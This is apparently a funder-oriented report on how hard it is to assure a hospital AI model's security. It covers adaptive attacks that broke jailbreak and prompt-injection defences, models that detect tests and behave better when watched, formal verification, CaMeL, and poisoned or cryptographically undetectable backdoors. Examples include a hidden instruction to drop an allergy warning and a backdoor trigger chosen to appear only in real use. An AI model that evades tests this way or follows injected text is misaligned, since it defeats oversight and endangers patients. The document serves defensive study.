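### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Researchers have had many chances to see how far the measured success rate of attacks can fall below the real one. They propose a defence, a change to a model or its surrounding system intended to make attacks fail, and report that few attacks succeed. Other researchers then run an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence.

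*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts early tests of defences against adversarial examples. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. A year later, they and Anish Athalye got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference.

The natural remedy was for the inventors of defences to run adaptive attacks themselves, and by 2020 nearly all of them did, but it didn't help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from the field's main conferences and circumvented every one. Most of the defences provided no extra robustness. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used tools that the field already had. The inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it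 for their own. In all but one case, the inventors acknowledged that the new attack worked, and in the remaining case they didn't reply.

Testing standards slipped when researchers began developing defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including carefully worded instructions, extra training on known attacks, and input or output filters. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the most resistant of the four filters let through 71%.

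These results could be misleading if the researchers had picked easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues say they chose defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one they chose. Nasr and colleagues also aimed for variety, but they didn't draw a random sample, and they warn that their rates are not comparable between defences. The record is good evidence that a defence's published success rate deserves little trust, but weaker evidence that all defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unskilled attackers. Some forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to resist them, have survived adaptive tests, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the method scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

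Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four of these studies. Academics commonly build careers by inventing defences, but only a fairly small group seems to have worked on breaking other people's. Without that group, many of these defences might still look strong. Funders therefore have a reason to pay people to break defences as well as build them.

### Red-teaming as a way to measure

Red-teaming is good at finding flaws, some of which a vendor can fix or work around, but it is much less reliable for measuring how secure a model is. The attack success rate depends on the team as well as the model, so a low rate may mean a strong model or a weak team.

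Nasr and colleagues offer some evidence of how much a test's result depends on who carries out the attack. More than 500 people attacked the defended models in an online competition they ran. On a subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. A vendor that used only the automated attack would have missed nearly a third of the successes. The comparison favours the humans, since it sets hundreds of people against one program. It also dates from October 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since then. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

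Testers often use another model to judge which attacks succeeded, because reading thousands of outputs is slow. But the judging model can itself be manipulated, and Nasr and colleagues found such models unreliable enough that they checked their successful attacks by hand.

A hospital comparing two vendors' red-team reports would need to know what each team knew about the defences, what access it had, how long it worked and who judged the results. Without those details, one model might look safer only because its red team tested it less thoroughly.

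### Models that detect a test

Tests can also mislead when nobody is attacking. Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results don't represent its behaviour in ordinary use, and even the rule of three no longer gives a valid bound on its failure rate.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The study assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. ROC-AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. The rise was largest at Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.89, but the older model was small and the newer one large, so size may explain some of the rise.

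Li and colleagues found that scores depended partly on which company's model had written the real-use transcripts, enough that the ranking could change. They also cite a 2025 study with a top score of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, but that study used different transcripts and questions. Still, every model Li and colleagues tested did far better than chance.

Li and colleagues measured only whether a model could spot a test when asked. It is harder to find out whether a model considers the question unprompted. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the count is only a lower bound, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, because a model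 may detect a test without mentioning it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning about being tested made one model refuse more requests and made others take fewer covert actions. It also describes a study of reasoning models with public weights, in which remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect varies between models in both size and direction. Evaluators therefore can't correct every score by the same amount.

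*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was aligned because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developers intend.

Most of this research concerns how a model behaves without interference from an attacker, but it has clear implications for security. Someone who plants a backdoor could choose a trigger that appears only in real use, such as the format of the hospital's live record numbers. The model would then pass every test on invented patients. The hospital could reduce the risk by running the model silently alongside its doctors on real cases before anyone acts on the model's drafts. That would make the test harder to detect, though it wouldn't reveal a trigger the attacker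 had not yet used.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark becomes less informative as people use it. Once the test problems are public, developers can train on them, sometimes by accident, which raises scores even if the model does no better on new problems. This is worse in security than elsewhere. Memorising medical questions still leaves a model with some medical knowledge, but training it to resist last year's attacks may give it no protection against new ones.

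Nasr and colleagues found that many defences were tested only on collections of old attacks. One defence had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark. When they kept the benchmark's tasks but replaced its attacks with adaptive ones, the rate rose to 96%. For two other defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. They also observed that defences with near-zero reported rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

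Keeping a test's problems secret may not be enough to keep the test reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they were being tested. If this happens outside the laboratory, publishing a description of a test's design could make the test less reliable even if no questions leaked.

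Evaluators can withhold part of a test, as the organisers of TrojAI did, or keep replacing it, as Li and colleagues intend users of their benchmark to do. But outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test, and when the problems change every year, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test.

### Questions a funder could support

A hospital would like to know roughly what it would cost to fool its model, but research on adaptive attacks has mostly not measured this. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They leave the question of how cheaply it could be done to future work. A funder could ask for a curve showing the attack's success rate at $100, $10,000 and $1 million of effort.

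Such a curve would still need careful reading, because the cheapest known attack sets only an upper limit on the real cost, and that limit will fall as attackers share what they learn. Attackers can also spread the cost over many victims. An attack that costs $1 million to develop and works on 200 hospitals with the same vendor costs $5,000 per hospital.

Costs are comparable only if the teams that measure them follow a common standard. Gekker and colleagues propose red-teaming specifications matched to the abilities of particular adversaries, and rank them among the most cost-effective priorities in their agenda. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from the proposal. A standard could include a test of the red team, in which an evaluator plants, say, ten weaknesses in a model and counts how many the team finds. A team that found only two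 would be poorly qualified to certify models. Even finding all ten would not show that the team could find naturally arising flaws, which might be harder to spot.

Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure for testing the 12 defences they examined, so they largely followed the procedure in each defence's original paper. A shared test facility could provide a common procedure, along with computing power, a stock of unpublished attacks and staff to keep it current. GARD and TrojAI both built something like this for earlier kinds of model, and the agenda of the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a meeting on research priorities, includes a session on evaluation infrastructure. The main difficulty would be getting vendors to submit their best models, since they could lose customers after a bad result. Vendors would have a reason to take part if hospitals refused to buy untested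 models.

When failures are too rare to observe, researchers need sound ways to combine limited testing with other evidence, including formal proof where possible. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours can be confident it will run for a million without failure only if they more or less believed this before the test. Most of the confidence must therefore come from the other evidence, and nobody has a good account of what could justify such a prior belief about an opaque model.

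It would also help to know whether any of these tests predict how well a model withstands attacks after release. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that after 20 years of building critical software, engineers still weren't collecting evidence on which methods had worked. A funder could avoid repeating that mistake fairly cheaply by paying for a register of how each model performed in testing before release and which attacks succeeded against it afterwards.

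## Proving that a system behaves as specified

Unlike a test, a proof can put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. If the vendor of a fracture-detection model could prove that no input change below a certain size makes the model miss a fracture, no attacker, however skilled, could cause a miss with a change that small. Researchers can now produce such proofs for fairly small networks and narrow properties.

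### Local robustness

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

In words, every input within distance ε of x receives the same label as x. For a scan, x is a list of pixel values, and researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 1/255, each pixel of an ordinary greyscale image may move one step lighter or darker. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3^50,176 such variants, a number with almost 24,000 digits, so it is impossible to test them all.

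The formula doesn't require the label to be right. A model that answers "no fracture" to every scan is perfectly robust.

### How a verifier checks it

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then usually applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier starts with the range allowed for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each output. If the lowest possible score for "fracture" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust at that scan.

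The calculated ranges are often too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and therefore that z lies between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The method's range for z is too wide because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

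Suppose the label changes if z falls below −3. Although z never falls that low, the simple method can't rule it out, so it returns "unknown". In a deep network these overestimates compound. Better methods carry formulas in terms of the original inputs through the whole network, which gives the exact range here but takes more memory. Both kinds of method are sound, meaning they never report a false claim as proved (unless the software has a bug).

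To replace "unknown" with a definite answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases. It treats a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative as two cases, each with a simpler network, and repeats the calculation for both. With 50 undecided ReLUs, there could be 2^50 cases, or more than a quadrillion.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that can verify every such network quickly. Running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether it violates the property. But a method that always found violations quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose inputs stand for the puzzle's yes-or-no variables. The output reaches a certain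 value only if the inputs solve the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

This result is about the worst case, and the hospital's network might be easier. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. But all these methods need the weights, which the hospital doesn't have. An outsider who can only send inputs may have to try every possible input, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 texts ten fragments long.

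### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter took a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It ignores the inside of the network, so it works at any size. The developer adds random noise to every pixel of a scan, with standard deviation σ, runs the model on many noisy copies and reports the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, no attacker can change the reported label by moving the scan less than

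R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the distribution lies. Distance is now the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula is derived from the worst case. Moving the scan a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The most harmful move is straight towards a flat boundary, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where the label changes. The share of copies with the original label then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R.

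With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The developer can only estimate p, but the rule of three works here because the defender draws the noise. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least about 0.99 with 95% confidence. Further sampling adds little, since even 100,000 copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 2.0.

For the hospital, a radius of 1.16 covers very little. On a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it works out like this:

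| Change to the scan | Distance | Within 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 1/255 | 0.88 | Yes |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.00 | Yes |
| Two pixels go from black to white | 1.41 | No |
| Every pixel darkens by 0.02 | 4.48 | No |
| A 10-by-10 mark changes its pixels by 0.5 | 5.00 | No |

An attacker therefore cannot change the model's output with invisible changes that are small enough to fall within the radius. This holds even if the model has a backdoor, because the formula is true for any weights. But the small corner mark that served as the trigger in the earlier poisoning example is well outside the radius, and so is the change caused by a new scanner that produces slightly darker images.

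The certificate also does not show that the label was right. It applies to one scan at a time, so the hospital would have to run the model hundreds of times per patient. Noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy and could hide a faint tumour, but halving σ halves the radius at the same p. The method noticeably reduced accuracy for Cohen and colleagues, who could certify correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The method as described covers the choice of a label, so it does not apply to a drug order drafted from a page of notes.

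### How large a network current tools can verify

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them on similarly priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

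That sounds better than it is, because many of the problems are easy. A deliberately basic tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46%.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed all 150,528 pixel values to change. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The competition also included an image generator with up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers in its input could vary.

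Results on transformers matter more for the hospital, because language models are transformers. The competition's benchmark of image-classifying transformers used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers kept shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. The designers also removed the easiest problems. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the remaining 200 within the time limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers warn that this benchmark may not expose a faulty tool.

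Large language models can be roughly a thousand times the size of VGG-16 and more than a million times the size of those transformers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models of up to about two billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, because the tools don't yet scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches the second layer of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. On that layer, its method certified 47.9% of one type of query when inputs could change by 0.001, compared with 0.2% for an established method.

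The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models. It also concludes that it isn't feasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The results of the 2026 competition don't contradict this assessment.

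A better verifier also can't prove that a model is robust if it isn't, and many aren't. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Sometimes the prediction should change, because synonyms are rarely exact. Developers can train for provable robustness, but this reduces accuracy. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, and 66.0% provably stayed correct when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital would be unwise to accept that loss of accuracy to defend against an attack it might never face.

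The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

### The specification problem

Even if the vendor could verify any formula on a model of any size, the hospital would still have to supply the formula. Nobody has one for "harmless" or "correct diagnosis", so the vendor would have to prove something else and hope it was close enough.

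Verification has worked best where engineers can write the required behavior as a formula. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can specify, for instance, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. When Katz and colleagues introduced these verification problems in 2017, some took days to solve and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

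As in the previous example, the specification for power grids comes from physics and engineering. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether neural networks that predict how to run a grid respect the limits on lines, generators and voltages, and balance the power at each node, to within a tolerance. The winning tool settled 68 of 69 cases.

For language, researchers have to use substitutes. Another benchmark concerns small networks that could screen questions put to a medical chatbot. Its designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same label. The top tools settled all 1,080 problems and found violations in 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist attack. The proofs for the other 418 don't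 mean that the network handles every paraphrase, because an attacker's wording could fall outside the box and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers. Most points inside the box probably don't correspond to any sentence.

A developer could instead use a second model to check whether outputs are harmless, and prove that it would accept every output of the first model. This proof would only show that the two models agree. An attacker would then look for harmful outputs that the second model accepts.

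The National Academies point out that, outside security, the image changes that matter most are ones like bad weather, which no simple limit on pixels describes. They suggest training a generative model to imitate such changes and verifying the system against that model's outputs. Proving this property would be more useful, but only if the model imitates the changes well.

The hospital can enforce a simple partial specification, such as the dose ceiling, with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any order above the ceiling, so it doesn't need to verify a neural network. If a program can check a property on each output, enforcing the property usually takes much less work than proving that the model will never violate it.

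### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a three-part framework for guaranteeing an AI system's safety even if the network itself cannot be verified. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of overloading a power line.

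In one version of the idea, an opaque model proposes a plan or a simple controller, along with a proof that the plan or controller is safe. A small trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust or understand the model. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so the most capable AI could be used to find them. There is some evidence that AI can also help build verification tools. A team generated the code for Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner and gave no wrong answers.

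The main objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model. A world model for the hospital would have to include how drugs act in a patient with three diseases and what a tired clinician does with a badly worded order, and medicine has no equations for either. Supporters could reply that bridge designers also rely on simplified models and add a safety margin. That is a good answer for accidents, but an attacker will look for gaps in the model. Cryptographers learned this when attackers recovered keys from ciphers that were sound on paper by measuring how long a computer took to run them.

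The proposal therefore seems promising for grids, factories and parts of aircraft, where the relevant physics is well understood and the system has a limited set of actions. It is much less useful for models that read and write free text. Proponents who expect it to make general-purpose AI safe need a world model that covers human behaviour, which nobody has shown how to build.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is paying for a serious attempt to prove that AI systems behave as specified, through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million in funding. As of April 2025, nine teams were working on applications in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project aims to use learning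 agents to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Its researchers plan to write safety specifications and build a set of test problems, because grid operators won't adopt such agents without guarantees. Another Oxford project applies probabilistic models to AI that runs business processes.

The choice of applications is sensible, and the grid project addresses the specification problem directly. A fair test of the programme would be whether one of these guarantees leads a grid operator to change what it allows an AI system to do, which would be a much stronger result than a proof about a simulated grid.

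### Proving properties of the software around the model

Engineers can also assume that an attacker will fool the model, and design the system to limit the harm that follows. They then need to prove properties only of the surrounding software, which people wrote and can read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle.

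Suppose a clinician asks an agent to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to the ward pharmacist. In CaMeL, one language model receives the clinician's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and sends the summary. A separate language model reads the letter and writes the summary, but it can't send anything or use any other tool. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks a policy, such as "information from a patient's record may go only to staff treating that patient".

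If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the hospital's records to a stranger, the instruction never reaches the model that decides what to do, so the program has no step that emails a stranger. If the letter influences a recipient's address, the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source and can block the message or prompt the clinician for a decision. Unlike the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, this design doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack, so a cleverer injection doesn't help.

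On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. CaMeL also typically used a little under three times as many tokens, the word fragments vendors bill for. For a hospital, the lower completion rate and higher token use seem acceptable. These figures date from 2025, and newer models may be better at writing the programs CaMeL runs.

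But CaMeL doesn't stop the attack on the hospital described earlier, in which a line of white type tells the model to leave out an allergy warning. The model that reads the letter can still follow that instruction and write a false summary, which the interpreter will then deliver to the correct recipient. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only corrupt text. The hospital could get some protection from a conventional program that compares each drug order with the allergies in the patient's structured record, but only if someone has entered the allergy there.

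Somebody also has to specify the policies, though it is easier to say who may receive a record than to define a correct diagnosis. Strict policies will interrupt clinicians with requests for approval, and people who see 50 such requests a day tend to stop reading them. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a program contacts an outside website depends on something private.

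CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that its interpreter has no serious bugs. Verifying ordinary software of this kind is expensive but feasible. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, or about $5 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year.

Experts who rank formal verification as a research priority may be thinking of mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without authorisation. Gekker and colleagues, whose participants ranked it ninth in importance, describe it this way. Such a guarantee would cover only one part of a hospital's assurance case, but it could cover that part reliably.

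### What money could change

Funding would probably produce results soonest for software that confines untrusted models, because the basic design exists and engineers know how to verify programs of moderate size. A few million dollars over two or three years could plausibly pay for a verified interpreter, a library of policies written with hospitals or banks, and trials that measure how often staff approve requests they should refuse. Vendors will do some of this work anyway but may keep the results to themselves, so funders should make publication a condition of their grants.

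Writing specifications for particular fields would take longer, perhaps three to five years, because it needs both people who can write formal logic and engineers or doctors who know the field. Power grids, aircraft and drug dosing are good places to start. A public specification for safe dosing would be useful whichever model a hospital bought, even if it were only used to check the model's output.

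Verification of small networks is already improving, and fairly modest grants could help. The VNN-COMP competition relied on two companies to pay for its computing in 2026, and its organisers say that running every entry has become expensive. Participation is growing: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools. The organisers also want benchmarks that track progress from year to year, which funders could use to judge whether their grants were working. AI-written tools such as Vibecheck may make this work cheaper, and would make independently checkable proofs more important.

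More hardware won't make it feasible to verify large language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two processors and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the results. Another method halved peak memory, but its bounds became far too loose on deeper networks. These savings are useful, but the gap for transformers is a factor of a million, and the number of cases to check can grow exponentially. A proof that covers a whole language model would need a new idea as well as a specification worth proving. A funder could reasonably support a few small, speculative projects on such ideas, but shouldn't promise hospitals results by a particular date.

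## Interpreting a model's internals to find hidden behaviour

The hospital cannot currently determine, by testing or by proof, whether the vendor's model contains a backdoor. A backdoored model handles ordinary patients just as a sound one would, so a year of good results is little evidence that the model is sound. Trying random inputs is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a string of ten letters and digits, there are about 3.7 × 10^15 possible strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century.

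Nobody can find the trigger just by inspecting the weights either, so a model's opacity helps an attacker hide something in it. Interpretability researchers try to address this opacity by explaining a model's outputs in terms of its internal computations.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker doesn't have to work for the vendor, because developers train large models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

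Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) collaborated on the study. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

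At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

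Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, though, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A backdoor that made the hospital's model drop one kind of warning for one kind of patient might need many more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study makes it much harder to argue that the volume of clean text protects large models, but it doesn't show that anyone could compromise the hospital's model with 250 web pages.

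### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest vendor is a worse problem than a dishonest outsider because the vendor controls all of the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to tell them which insignificant digits to change so that the model approves their loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past loans and finds nothing wrong.

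To state their theorem, let h be the classifier that an honest company would have delivered, with outputs +1 and −1. The dishonest company delivers a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the key lets it quickly find a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T accepts h) − P(T accepts h̃)|

is negligible, meaning too small to be of any practical use. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two settings:

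| What the buyer can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outputs for inputs it chooses | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Everything, including the weights and training data | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer | Certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

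The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The company adds a component that treats some unimportant digits of the application as a signature on the rest, and flips the network's answer if the signature is valid. Since the bank can't forge signatures, it can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is true even if the bank has the weights, though it might then notice the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise.

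The second construction leaves no visible sign, but it works only for networks whose training begins by drawing random numbers that stay fixed. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the numbers from a rigged source. To tell these numbers from properly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The theorem shows that no efficient program can reliably tell clean models from backdoored ones by querying them alone, and that even with full access no efficient program can do so for every kind of model. It also limits formal verification. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored model as robust, so certifying only the clean version would reveal the backdoor. Therefore, wherever a fully undetectable backdoor is possible, no efficient verifier could certify the clean version either.

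But the theorem doesn't imply that most backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors caught many that an attacker might plausibly use. The full-access result also doesn't cover large language models, whose developers start with random weights and then adjust every one many times. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that their method extends to other networks, but it is not yet known whether such a backdoor could survive normal training.

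The theorem also doesn't help an outsider who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who acts only through the labels on training examples can't get this kind of secrecy. If training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a program that recognises them too. Experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters fit this account.

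The defender needs the model's weights and a collection of known triggers, and will often have those triggers only after an attack. The hospital's vendor could use Kaneko's method to investigate an incident, but the hospital couldn't use it to confirm that a model is safe before buying it. The paper is also a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

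### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. It is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. The defender doesn't ask the model about x, which might contain a trigger. It picks r at random, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Each query looks like a random input by itself, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the typical answer makes an error less likely still.

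This needs no access to the weights, so in principle the hospital could do it alone. The proofs hold only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has such a formula for tumours on scans, and for tasks that do have one, the hospital probably doesn't need an opaque model.

Randomised smoothing doesn't require finding the backdoor either, but a vendor that knows how much noise the hospital adds can choose a larger trigger.

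### How looking inside could help

Interpretability might find backdoors that are not cryptographic, which probably includes most real ones. An investigator would begin by looking for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to something a person can name. Activations are the numbers each layer computes while processing an input.

An investigator who knows what to look for, such as deception, can train a linear probe. She collects activations from honest and deceptive answers and fits a list of weights w so that the score w · a is high when the activations a come from a deceptive answer and low otherwise. If she doesn't know what to look for, she can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A person or a language model then labels each entry by reading the texts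 that activate it most strongly. In the hospital's model, an entry that responded only to one patient's name would be worth investigating.

She then has to check that the feature causes the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. The usual experiment, called steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations, giving

a′ = a + cv,

and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A careful experimenter will also try random directions of the same size, because a hard enough push in any direction is likely to change something.

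An experiment can succeed in changing a model's answers and still mislead researchers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models in a direction associated with honesty, which often caused the models to admit to faults they didn't have.

If a feature passes these checks, the vendor can monitor it by running a probe on every order and sending high-scoring orders to a person for review. This could catch a backdoor without anyone knowing its trigger, because the probe only has to detect the model's internal state when it drafts a deliberately wrong order. However, researchers can train the probe only on examples they have constructed, and a real backdoor may look different.

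### What blind audits have found

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the planted objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

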